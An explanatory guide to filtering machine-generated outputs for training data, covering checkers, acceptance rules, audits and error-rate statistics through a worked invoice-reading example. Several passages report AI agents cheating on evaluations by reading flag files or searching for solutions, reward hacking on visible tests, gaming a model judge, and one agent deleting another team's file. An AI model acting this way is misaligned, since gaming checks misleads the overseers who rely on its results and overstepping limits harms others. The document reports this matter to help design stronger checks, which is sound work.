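# Checking machine-generated outputs before they are accepted as training data

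## How machine outputs become training data

A machine-learning model learns from examples, each of which pairs an input with the output its developers want. People used to write or label most of those examples by hand. In many systems, a model now produces them by attempting a large number of tasks, and the attempts that pass a check become training data for the next model. Developers build data sets this way for mathematical reasoning, database queries, robot perception and reading scanned documents. The check sometimes accepts wrong outputs, which the next model then learns from.

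The *generator* is the model or automated process whose outputs are candidates for the data set. The *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects an output: a rule, a test, a proof checker, another model or a person. Many papers call it a verifier. The two work together in a loop:

1. The generator attempts each task, once or several times.
2. The checker applies the *acceptance rule*, the written condition an output must meet before it can enter the data set.
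3. The pipeline stores the outputs that pass and drops or sets aside the rest.
4. Engineers train a model on the stored outputs, usually mixed with other data.
5. They test the new model on tasks it did not train on.
6. If the results are good enough, they release it.
7. The new model takes over as generator and the loop starts again.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes one round of this loop at large scale. Researchers at Tencent, who were building a vision-language model for robots, had their generator attempt each query four times. They kept an attempt only if its final answer scored above a set threshold against the known answer and a language model judged its reasoning coherent and grounded in the image. They also favoured queries on which the remaining attempts agreed. This left about one million examples. The team then trained a fresh model from an earlier checkpoint (a saved state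 of the weights), because training the generator further would have carried over its narrow range of behaviour. They stopped after this round.

Those filters differ in strength. A match with a known answer is direct evidence that the answer is right, while agreement between attempts is only indirect evidence, because a model can make the same mistake every time. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a document reader whose training labels come from agreement among three models, and warns that the agreement score is "not a calibrated probability" of a correct label.

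A pipeline can quarantine an output instead of accepting or rejecting it. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model for workplace tasks. A recorded attempt becomes eligible for training only when the pipeline can link it to the exact release of the task, its effects on the environment, and a frozen grade. The pipeline quarantines attempts if the evidence is incomplete or the grade does not clearly match the outcome.

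### Why developers train on machine outputs

Machine outputs become training data partly because human-made data is scarce. Large language models need trillions of words, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the limited supply of human writing may restrict their further growth. The shortage is more immediate in narrower fields. *Typhoon OCR 2* (2026) reports that public collections of Thai documents rarely record page layout or reading order. Its developers therefore had larger models label the pages, checked the labels with rules and a model judge, and sent selected cases to people.

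In *OCRia-nano-1*, Markewich and Suo (2026) built a small document reader for ordinary processors. Much of the public training data was off limits for commercial use, so they generated labels by machine and had a second reader transcribe each line. They kept a label only if the character error rate between the two transcriptions was at most 0.15, or roughly 15 wrong characters in every hundred. On text taken from PDF files, this filter dropped 3% of the Latin-script text, but 63% of the text in right-to-left scripts and 53% of the text in a mixed group of other scripts. Markewich and Suo attribute the difference to the second reader's weakness on those scripts. Many of the discarded labels were therefore probably correct.

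Cost is another reason to use machine outputs. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* reports that AI companies use machine-made examples where human ones would be difficult or expensive to get, such as examples of reasoning over long documents or of web search. But the price per generated output understates the price per usable one. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compared what a fixed budget buys, cleaning and filtering removed roughly half of the raw candidates across a helpfulness task and a summarization task. Those filters dealt largely with format, length and near-duplicates, and a further check for correctness would have removed more.

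The third reason, and the one that makes the arrangement plausible, is that checking an output is often easier than producing it. According to Transformer, people find it hard to create new high-quality examples but comparatively easy to verify ones written by a model. A program that takes an hour to write may run in a second. Reading a smudged invoice is difficult, but adding up the amounts that a model reports is trivial. However, an easy check usually covers only part of what makes an output correct.

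Training models on machine outputs is older than language models. In *Pseudo-Label*, Lee (2013) trained an image classifier on its own most probable answers "as if they were true labels", with no outside check. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) added a check. They had a language model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that reached the known answer, retrained the original model on it, and repeated the process.

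### Accepting an output and accepting a model

The loop contains two decisions. The checker decides whether an output may enter the data set, and somebody later has to decide whether the retrained model is fit for use. These decisions need different evidence, so a good result on one does not settle the other.

In *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter language model wrote short Lua programs and predicted four times what each would print. If at least one prediction was wrong, the program joined the training pool, and the Lua interpreter supplied the correct output by running it. The labels therefore never depended on the model's own judgement. After each round, a check inside the training loop compared the retrained model with its predecessor on 400 held-out programs to decide which would generate the next batch. A separate examiner program, whose questions the training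 code never opened, determined whether the model had improved.

Correct labels did not guarantee a better model. On a freshly drawn exam of 2,340 programs, average accuracy over four parallel runs showed no real gain after the first round, moving from 8.3% to 8.7%. It then rose to 13.8% and 16.7% as the pool grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100. The gate could not replace the exam, because it passed every candidate with any net gain on its 400 programs and rejected none in these runs.

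Imperfect labels can also help. Lee trained a network on 600 labelled images of handwritten digits, and its test error fell from 8.57% to 5.03% when it was also trained on its own unchecked predictions, some of which must have been wrong. Data quality matters, but only testing the model can show whether it has improved.

Such a test needs data of its own, and developers usually divide their data into three sets. The model adjusts its weights using the examples in the *training set*. Developers use the *validation set* to make choices about training, such as when to stop or which of several versions to keep. Those choices favour versions that happen to do well on the validation set, so its results gradually become too optimistic. Developers therefore make the final measurement on a *test set* that played no part in the choices. The European Commission's text of *Article 3*, the list of definitions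 in the EU's AI Act, makes similar distinctions as of May 2026. It defines testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" before a system goes on the market, and says the validation set may be part of the training set.

*NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a framework for making synthetic data, uses "validation" to mean checking outputs before they become data. The term can be confusing because this kind of validation has nothing to do with a validation set.

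Developers use a *sealed test set* under stricter rules. They keep its items out of both training and model selection, and they limit in advance how many times they will use it. Each item needs a *reference answer*, which is an answer established independently of the generator. If the reference answers came from the generator, a retrained model could score well by repeating the generator's mistakes.

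### The invoice reader's first pass

To illustrate the errors a checker can make, suppose a company wants a model that reads supplier invoices. It has 1,000 invoices, half of them clean scans and half poor ones. A reading is correct if the supplier, date, line items and total all match the paper invoice. On a single attempt, the model correctly reads 60% of the clean scans and 2% of the poor ones.

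The checker adds up the line items in a machine's reading of an invoice and accepts the reading if the sum equals the total. It accepts 95% of correct readings and rejects the other 5% because some genuine invoices do not add up this way, for instance when a discount appears only next to the total. It also accepts 10% of wrong readings, such as those with the right amounts but the wrong date.

CloudScan, an invoice service from Tradeshift, took into account whether candidate totals added up when it assigned amounts to fields. According to *CloudScan* (2017), its training examples came from invoices that users had validated on screen. *Information Extraction from Heterogeneous Documents without Ground Truth Labels* (Bhattacharyya and Tripathi, 2024) dealt with receipts and invoices from Amazon employees. These varied in language, format and image quality and often had no labels, so a model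 generated the labels for training.

With one attempt per invoice, the expected results of the first pass are as follows. They are averages, hence the halves.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 294.5 | 15.5 | 310 |
| Wrong | 69 | 621 | 690 |
| Total | 363.5 | 636.5 | 1,000 |

The *true acceptance rate* is the share of correct outputs that the checker accepts, which is 294.5 out of 310, or 95%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, which is 69 out of 690, or 10%. Each is calculated from one row of the table. *Precision* is calculated from the first column and is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, about 295 out of 364, or 81%. Almost one in five readings in the resulting data set is therefore wrong, even though the checker accepts only one in ten wrong readings.

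*Yield* is the number of tasks for which the checker accepts at least one output, here about 364. More attempts at the rejected invoices would raise the yield. The *retry limit* is the most attempts the pipeline makes at a task before setting it aside, and in this first pass it is one.

The company knows only the bottom row of this table, 364 accepted and 636 rejected, because its logs don't record which readings were right. To estimate the rest, it needs an *audit sample*, which is a set of outputs drawn at random and judged by a more reliable method than the checker, such as a person with the original invoice. *VisionFoundry* (2026), on synthetic images for teaching visual perception, reports such an audit. People labelled 140 candidates by hand. The filter had accepted 99 correct candidates and 1 wrong one, and had rejected 10 correct and 30 wrong. That gives a true acceptance rate of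 90.8%, a false acceptance rate of 3.2% and a precision of 99%, although the false acceptance rate is based on a single error among 31 wrong candidates.

An audit is also the way to find mistakes that the checker's design prevents it from catching. A *shared error* is one that the generator and the checker, or two checkers, both make on the same item. If the company used a second reading model as its checker, both models might misread the same smudged 8 as a 3. *Self-confirming validation* is a check that passes outputs because it relies on the same model, data or assumptions that produced them. For example, if the invoice reader fills in an illegible total by adding up the line items it has read, a check that the items add up to the total will always pass, whatever the paper shows. These errors can build up over successive rounds, and repeated training on the outputs of earlier models can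 also lead to *model collapse*, a loss of quality and variety.

### Why precision changes when the checker does not

Let *p* be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct, *T* the true acceptance rate and *F* the false acceptance rate. Out of all outputs, a share *pT* is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*F* is wrong and accepted. Precision is the correct part of what the checker accepts:

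precision = *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the same expression for a related problem, in which a system generates many answers and submits one that a verifier has accepted. In that problem, the expression gives the upper limit on how often the submitted answer is right, however many answers the system generates.

For all the invoices together, *p* is 0.31, and the formula returns the 81% from the table. The two kinds of scan look very different when taken separately:

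| | Share correct (*p*) | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scans | 60% | 285 | 20 | 93% |
| Poor scans | 2% | 9.5 | 49 | 16% |
| All invoices | 31% | 294.5 | 69 | 81% |

The checker is the same in every row. On poor scans it receives 490 wrong readings and only 10 correct ones, so even if it accepts a small share of the wrong readings, they outnumber the correct ones. Poor scans make up about 16% of the accepted data but contribute 71% of its errors.

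The odds that an accepted output is correct equal the odds before checking, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by *T*/*F*. The sum check multiplies the odds by 9.5. For clean scans, the odds start at 1.5 to 1 and end at about 14 to 1. For poor scans, they start at 1 to 49 and end at roughly 1 to 5. For 90% precision on poor scans, with *T* still at 95%, the false acceptance rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.2%. A better generator would also help. If the model read 10% of poor scans correctly, the same sum check would give a precision of 51%.

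A precision figure from one project therefore does not carry over to another. With the error rates from the *VisionFoundry* audit, a generator that was right only 2% of the time would produce accepted data with a precision of about 36%, compared with the 99% found in the audit. This calculation also assumes that *T* and *F* stay the same when the material gets harder, as the invoice example does for simplicity. Iyengar allows both rates to vary from task to task, and the uneven losses across scripts that Markewich and Suo report are a good reason to measure *T* and *F* separately for each kind of input.

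## Writing the acceptance rule and choosing the checks

A team has to define a correct output before it can measure the checker's true and false acceptance rates, and it should write that definition down before generation starts. Once people see how few outputs pass, they are tempted to loosen the definition to fit what the generator produces.

A description of the ideal answer is not enough. Two correct outputs can differ, and for some outputs nobody can tell whether they are correct. A rule for the invoice reader might look like this:

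| Field | Correct if it gives | Allowed variation | Unclear if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | the company that issued the invoice | "Ltd" for "Limited", capital letters | the page shows two company names and marks neither as the issuer |
| Date | the date of issue | any format that fixes the day | the page has 03/04/2026 and no clue to the country |
| Line items | every line with its amount | lines in a different order | a handwritten correction covers an amount |
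| Total | the amount payable | with or without the currency sign | the scan is illegible at that spot |

It is easy to overlook that a correct output can take more than one form. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, built tests for 26,600 competitive programming problems and found that for 25.4% of them, a plain text comparison with the expected output was not enough. Some of these problems, for example, ask for a set of items in any order. A rule that ignores such variation rejects the same kind of correct answer every time, so the next model is never trained on it.

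The team should store unclear cases separately, as in the quarantine in *Occamy-1.0*, and note why each one is unclear. Some of them will show that the rule is incomplete. Developers using TensorFlow's data-validation library can then fix the data, or update the rule if the unexpected value is legitimate, such as a new category (TensorFlow, 2018). After an update, the team should apply the new rule to every output, including those already rejected, so that the data set doesn't mix two definitions of "correct".

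Most checks can test only part of the rule. For example, a program can't confirm that a date matches the paper invoice without some access to that invoice. The checks below run roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most.

### Format, range and duplicate checks

A program can confirm with little computation that a reading contains all four fields, that the date exists in the calendar and that the amounts are numbers of a sensible size. Databases have long enforced such conditions through a *schema*, a formal description of what a valid record looks like. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, Breck and colleagues (2019) describe a system that brought this practice to machine-learning pipelines at Google, where hundreds of product teams used it to monitor several petabytes of data a day. They note that such pipelines "soldier on" when the data takes an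 unexpected form, so the model learns from the bad values without anything crashing.

TensorFlow says its library catches typical problems such as empty fields, values outside the expected range, and labels mistakenly included among the inputs, where they give away the answer during training. The library can also infer a schema from existing data, which is convenient when people already trust that data. But if the schema were inferred from a generator's own outputs, the generator's habitual mistakes would count as normal.

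Duplicate checks compare each new output with those already stored. Copies do harm because they give some examples extra weight. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a model to write video games. When they added 67 exact copies of projects already in its training set, the share of its attempts that launched without errors fell from 8.8% to 5.6%.

All these checks test only whether an output looks like a valid answer. An invoice reading with the wrong supplier and date passes if both values look plausible.

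### Comparison with a reference answer

When a reference answer exists, comparing the output with it takes little effort and gives strong evidence of whether the output is correct. Obtaining reference answers takes more work, and they can be wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 267 tasks from published benchmarks for AI agents (models that act through software tools) and discarded five because the answer key contradicted the task's own rules about what a solution may leave out.

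A match also doesn't show how the generator got the answer. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises, in which a model proves success by finding a secret piece of text called a flag. Under ordinary instructions the average pass rate was 41.5%, but an audit of the recorded attempts put the rate of honest solutions at 26.1%. In the other passes, models had searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the evaluation's own files. Explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The US standards agency NIST calls it *solution contamination* when an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have.

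If the generator takes a shortcut to the right answer, a correct match is still enough when the pipeline stores only the four fields of an invoice. But if the pipeline stores the whole attempt, including every search and command, the next model learns the shortcut along with the answer. The acceptance rule then also needs to limit which tools and sources the generator may use.

### Running the output

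When the output is a program, the checker can run it, but how much a successful run shows depends on the conditions for passing. Zhou and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model turn one-paragraph briefs into complete projects for Godot, a video-game engine. Their build check opened and closed the project, and could accept it even if the engine could not read its scripts. Their strict launch test also ran the engine once, but required a normal exit with no errors in reading scripts, loading files or finding resources. The build check accepted 887 of 888 candidates, but only 73 of the 888 also passed the launch test, so the build check's precision as evidence that a game starts properly was about 8%.

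The team then compared the two checks as filters for training data. They added 67 accepted projects to the same 111 reference projects, varying only which check had accepted them. Of the 67 projects accepted by the build check, 54 failed the launch test. The resulting models wrote games for 25 new briefs, all for types of game that were absent from training. A model trained on the reference projects alone produced a cleanly launching game in 8.8% of attempts. Adding projects accepted by the launch test raised this to 13.6%, while adding those accepted by the build check gave 8.6%. Each check took one run of the engine per candidate, so the stricter launch test required no extra runs per candidate. However, far fewer candidates pass it, so more must be generated to get the same number of accepted projects.

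A game can launch cleanly without matching the brief. After three rounds of training on launch-tested projects, 42.2% of attempts launched cleanly, but only about 14% both launched and implemented the brief, according to a separate model judge not used in training.

Unit tests come closer to the intended behaviour. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Zhou and colleagues repeated their comparison on introductory problems from APPS, a public collection of programming exercises, with a 4-billion-parameter model that initially solved 20.4% of 470 held-out problems. They built three sets of 1,300 programs from the model's own attempts:

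| Programs in the training set | Change in held-out accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | +5.15 |
| Passed at least half the tests, but not all | +2.11 |
| Had valid syntax, but did not pass every test | −0.10 |

A further experiment fixed the number of programs and varied the share that passed every test. The accuracy gain shrank roughly in proportion to that share, from 7.4 points when every program passed to 3.6 points when half did.

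Accepting wrong programs affected accuracy more than rejecting correct ones. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs, while keeping the training set the same size and covering the same problems, changed accuracy by only 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the set with wrong programs lowered accuracy by 1.58 points. For this kind of training, a strict check is better as long as enough outputs pass it. The balance can differ in reinforcement learning, where the check rewards or penalises each attempt directly, so a false rejection pushes the model away from a correct attempt.

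Passing a test shows only that a program works on the inputs tested. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs, in which software breaks unstated rules about how it should work, rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. He et al. report that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, so some of the programs counted as correct in the experiments above probably were not. In CodeContests, another public collection, 46% of the programs that pass give right answers but run too slowly to pass tests written by people.

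He and colleagues tried to write better tests automatically. They had a language model write a few small test inputs and programs that generate larger ones. Some of these programs covered each category of answer, while others targeted cases where a naive solution would fail or run out of time. The team got the expected outputs by running up to eight human-written solutions and required two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs.

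The team then judged programs written by three language models for 1,253 problems, using the contest sites' official tests or verdicts as the truth. For programs by the weakest of the three, a 7-billion-parameter model, the new tests had an average precision of 79%, compared with 61% for TACO, an existing test collection. On the hardest problems, the figures were 56% and 18%. With only the inputs that the language model had written directly, precision on those hardest problems was 8%. On programs written by people, TACO had slightly higher precision (81% against 79%) but rejected more correct programs. The team attributes the difference to models more often writing programs that work but are too slow, which large test inputs expose. A test suite that is good enough for checking people's programs may therefore be too weak for checking a model's.

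Training with better tests did not always improve the model. In reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, the new tests raised a 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy from 38.5% to 39.4%, while TACO's tests lowered it to 37.0%. Training the model instead on its own passing programs lowered accuracy to 36.0%, but raised the share of problems it solved at least once in ten attempts from 56% to 60%. The final evaluation had only 105 problems, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

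### Checkers that models write

A pipeline with thousands of different tasks may need thousands of checkers, and developers increasingly have models write those too. To measure how well this works, Yin and colleagues gave 19 models the instructions and environment for each of 222 tasks and asked for a program that would accept or reject any attempt. The tasks involved calling software tools, changing records in simulated services, or repairing code. The team then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, which included valid alternatives to the reference solution, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks on the checker.

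Every model's checkers were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting correct ones. Depending on the model, they rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of wrong solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of correct ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of wrong ones.

Most false rejections came from checkers that rejected everything. In one banking task, the model's checker rejected all nine valid solutions because the model had left an allowed query off its list of permitted tools. Yin and colleagues traced 16 faulty checkers. In eight cases, the model had tested its checker only on solutions that the mistaken condition allowed. In the other eight, it had never seen its checker accept a correct solution. The team chose these cases to explain known failures, so the counts do not show how common each cause is.

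A team can guard against both failures before generation starts. It should first trace every condition in the checker to a task requirement. It should then confirm that a known correct output passes, and that it still passes after changes the rule allows. Finally, it should alter that output to break one requirement at a time and confirm that the checker rejects each altered version.

Published checkers also need to be checked for faults. Yin and colleagues excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the source material. In 35 of those 45, the fault was that the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

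### Proof checkers

A proof checker, such as the widely used Lean, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Unlike tests, which sample a program's behaviour, a proof covers every case within its statement.

Proofs about real software used to take years of expert work, which ruled them out for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol.

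A proof checker certifies the formal statement, which may differ from what its author meant. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts a list, but the formal statement only requires each item in the output to be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and its proof would be valid, because the statement doesn't require the output to contain the original items.

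Real proofs have limits of this kind too. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic's proofs apply to 239 specified entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, they show that the programs exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. An image library could meet that standard and still decode every picture in the wrong colours.

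*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in writing the statement to be proved. The 6.5 million lines of proof in *AlphaProof Code* rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. Mistakes in that trusted part do not show up as failed proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports one such mistake, which weakened a theorem, although Claude proved the stronger version anyway. The software that runs verified code can also have bugs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how testing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory error in the Lean runtime on which it ran.

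In a training pipeline, people should approve the formal statements before the generator starts, and the generator should be unable to change them. Chaudhuri and colleagues follow this arrangement, using Lean to check each proof against an already approved specification.

### Model judges and gameable scores

Many outputs, such as summaries or game artwork, can't be checked by running a test or verifying a proof. Developers often have a language model score these outputs, then accept those above a threshold. A high score shows only that the output has features the scoring model rewards, and that model may make the same mistakes as the one that generated the output.

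A check is *gameable* if its score can rise without the work improving. Zhou and colleagues found an example in the official judge of their video-game benchmark. When an agent replaced plain coloured rectangles with ready-made pictures, without changing the game's code, the judge's art score rose to 1.8 times its previous level. Randomly chosen pictures raised the score as much as relevant ones. The judge gave the same frame nearly the same score each time, so repeating the judgement would not have exposed the problem.

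A weak score remains a weak check wherever the threshold is set. When Zhou and colleagues accepted every APPS program that passed at least a quarter of its tests, 44% of the accepted programs passed all their tests. Raising the threshold to half the tests increased this to 58%. A team should choose a threshold by measuring precision on labelled outputs, because a given score has no fixed meaning.

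Tests and other automatic checks can be gamed too. For instance, a nearly empty project might launch without errors, and Zhou and colleagues required at least three files as well as a clean launch. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. These results are a reason to hide some tests from the generator and to keep accepted outputs away from other agents until a stronger check has confirmed them.

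How often a generator exploits such weaknesses varies widely. The AI safety company Gray Swan publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates among 20 models in early December 2026 ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

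These rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios and do not predict a particular checker's false acceptance rate, but they suggest that a team should retest a gameable check whenever it changes the generator.

### Human review

A person with the original invoice can check every field, recognise an allowed variation that nobody wrote down, and notice that the rule itself is wrong. But human review is slow and expensive, and it covers only what reaches the reviewer. When NIST searched old test records for cheating, a software tool first picked out suspicious records, and staff then confirmed each successful case that NIST reported. This review could remove false alarms but, as NIST acknowledges, could not find cheating that the tool had missed.

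How outputs are presented to reviewers also matters. Succinct's engineers found most of the issues in their formal proofs only after they had built a tool that made the material easier to read. For invoices, a tool might show the scan beside the extracted fields. Few teams can review everything, so human time is best spent on writing the rule, deciding unclear cases, and judging audit samples.

### The order of the checks

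Most pipelines accept an output only if it passes several checks. For *AGENT2WORLD*, Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025) collected examples of a model building simulated environments and kept only those whose finished program ran, passed its unit tests and, where applicable, behaved properly in simulated use. Checks that never ran the program in this way missed errors such as goals a player could not reach.

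If each check judges an output on its own and always gives the same verdict, the order of the checks affects the cost but not which outputs are accepted. A useful rule is to divide each check's cost by the share of outputs it rejects, and to run the check with the lowest result first. Suppose one check costs 1 cent and rejects 10% of outputs, while another costs 3 cents and rejects 60%. If they reject outputs independently, running the 1-cent check first costs 3.7 cents per output on average, and running the 3-cent check first costs 3.4 cents.

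Removing near-duplicates is an exception, because it compares outputs with one another. It should come after the checks for correctness, or the pipeline may keep a wrong version and discard the right one.

Each extra check also rejects some correct outputs. Three checks that each accept 95% of correct outputs would together accept about 86% if their errors were independent. An extra check is worth adding when it tests a part of the acceptance rule that the others do not.

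For the invoice reader, a sensible sequence would be:

| Check | What a pass certifies | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | All four fields are present and plausible | Any field |
| Sum of the line items | The amounts are consistent with the total | Supplier, date, item descriptions |
| List of known suppliers | The company deals with a supplier of that name | The invoice may come from another supplier on the list |
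| Matching purchase order | The supplier and amounts fit a real order | The date |
| Person with the original invoice | All four fields match the paper | Slips by the reviewer |

If the sum check ran before human review, the reviewer would not have to read the roughly 636 readings that the check rejected in the first pass. The few correct readings among them would be lost, however, unless the company set aside invoices with discounts as unclear.

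A correct total does not show that the supplier's name is correct. If the model reads every amount correctly but takes the name from a delivery firm's logo, the line items still add up. Checking the name against the list of suppliers would also miss the mistake if the company buys from that delivery firm. Catching it requires evidence tied to that particular invoice, such as the purchase order or the original document.

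## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

The invoice company knows which mistakes its sum check can miss, but not how often the check misses them. The company can estimate this by comparing a sample of readings with the original invoices.

### Drawing and judging the sample

An audit needs to include rejected outputs as well as accepted ones. A sample of accepted outputs can show the checker's precision, but not how many correct outputs it rejected. It can't show the false acceptance rate either, because most of the wrong outputs are among the rejected ones. The *VisionFoundry* team labelled every candidate from one production run for this reason.

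A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Before anyone sees a result, fix the sample size and the groups to report separately, such as clean and poor scans.
2. Draw outputs at random from the accepted pile and from the rejected pile.
3. Mix the two and remove the checker's verdict and score.
4. Have a person judge each output against the original evidence, with "unclear" as a permitted answer.
5. Give a random part of the sample to a second person, and have a third settle disagreements.
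6. Fill in the two-by-two table and compute each rate with an interval.

The sampled items should be independent of one another. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) advise sampling whole images in text recognition rather than single boxes within them. For the company, the unit to sample is the whole invoice, because one coffee stain could make the model misread five lines, and those five errors would not be independent.

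Reviewers who can see the checker's verdict tend to shift their judgments towards it, which makes the checker look more accurate than it is. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tested a model judge against human labels, acknowledges this flaw in its labelling form.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and when errors are rare, these mistakes can outnumber the real errors. Suppose 1% of accepted readings are wrong, and a reviewer catches all of them but also marks 3% of the correct readings as wrong. The measured error rate will be about 4%, and three quarters of that will be the reviewer's mistakes. Judging some items twice exposes this problem, but the raw agreement rate is a poor measure because reviewers can agree by chance. Two reviewers who each passed 95% of items at random would agree on 90.5% of items. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement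 beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In the *VisionFoundry* audit, people and the filter agreed on 92% of candidates, compared with 62% expected by chance, so kappa was 0.79.

High agreement still doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two reviewers can make a shared error just as two models can.

### Filling in the table

Suppose the company judges 100 accepted and 100 rejected readings, with these results:

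| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the sample | 81 | 2 |
| Wrong in the sample | 19 | 98 |
| Readings that each sampled one stands for | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Estimated correct in the whole pile | 294 | 13 |
| Estimated wrong in the whole pile | 69 | 624 |

The company sampled 100 of the 364 accepted readings and 100 of the 636 rejected ones, so accepted readings are over-represented. Weighting each group back to its real size gives an estimated false acceptance rate of 10% (69 of 693 wrong readings) and a true acceptance rate of 96% (294 of 307 correct readings). Without the weighting, the false acceptance rate would come out too high, at 16% (19 of 117).

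Weighting also lets a team deliberately sample some items more often than others. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes how to use a model to help choose which items people label while keeping the confidence intervals valid.

An audit of machine-written mathematical checkers shows how easily error rates get confused. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) built 4,707 false conjectures by deleting a condition from a true theorem. For each conjecture, a language model wrote a small Python program to test whether a proposed counterexample really disproves it. A team member with graduate training in the relevant mathematics then judged 177 outputs from the trained models without relying on the programs' verdicts. Of the 101 outputs the programs had accepted, 99 were valid, and of the 76 they had rejected, 74 were invalid.

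Zouak and colleagues report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0%, which is the share of *accepted* outputs that were wrong (2 of 101) and corresponds to a precision of 98%. The 3.2% in the *VisionFoundry* audit is the share of *wrong* outputs that were accepted. Converting one into the other requires knowing what share of all outputs the checker accepts. Zouak and colleagues' counts would imply a false acceptance rate of about 0.2% if the mathematical checkers accepted 10% of all outputs, and about 15% if they accepted 90%.

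Two of the four disputed verdicts were acceptances and two were false rejections. One accepted output didn't contradict the theorem's conclusion, and the other described an impossible mathematical object. One false rejection occurred because the model's instructions used a shortened name for a Python object, which the checker didn't recognise. In the other, the conjecture was still true after the deletion, so the model correctly answered that no counterexample existed, but the checker could only accept a counterexample. Neither false rejection came from faulty logic in the checker, so a review of its code alone might have missed both.

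### How much a sample can show

In the invoice audit, 19 of 100 accepted readings were wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate is roughly 12% to 28%, which corresponds to a precision of 72% to 88%. There would be less than a 2.5% chance of finding 19 or more errors in a sample of 100 if the true error rate were below 12%, or of finding 19 or fewer if it were above 28%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many judgements.

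This is the *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval. Klie and colleagues advise against the simpler interval that many textbooks teach, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because it performs badly when errors are rare. If the sample contains no errors, that interval has a width of zero, which wrongly implies that the data is certain to be free of errors.

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a team needs to check at least 299 random outputs and find no errors. If 1% of outputs were wrong, this is the smallest sample for which the chance of finding no errors, 0.99 to the power 299, is below 5%. A plan that allows one error needs 473 outputs. The team must choose between these plans before sampling, because extending the sample each time an error turns up would weaken the guarantee.

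These numbers assume a very large set. For a small one, Klie and colleagues recommend a calculation that accounts for the set shrinking as the auditor works through it. If the auditor checks 192 of the company's 364 accepted readings and finds no errors, that is enough to show that at most 3 of the 364 are wrong. This result covers only those 364 readings, so a claim about invoices the company has yet to process still requires the larger number.

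The width of an interval depends on how many items are in the relevant row or column of the table, which can be far fewer than the whole audit covered. The *VisionFoundry* filter rejected 10 of 109 correct candidates, which gives an interval of about 4% to 16%. It accepted 1 of 31 incorrect candidates, a false acceptance rate of 3.2% with an interval of about 0.1% to 17%. Precision is known much more precisely, at 95% or more, because the audit covered 100 accepted candidates.

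Precision is enough for judging data from the same generator and tasks, but predicting precision for a weaker generator requires the false acceptance rate. The earlier estimate that a generator with 2% correct outputs would give accepted data with 36% precision assumed a false acceptance rate of exactly 3.2%. Across the interval for that rate, the predicted precision ranges from 10% to 96%. *VisionFoundry* describes its agreement figure as indicative because it comes from a single run.

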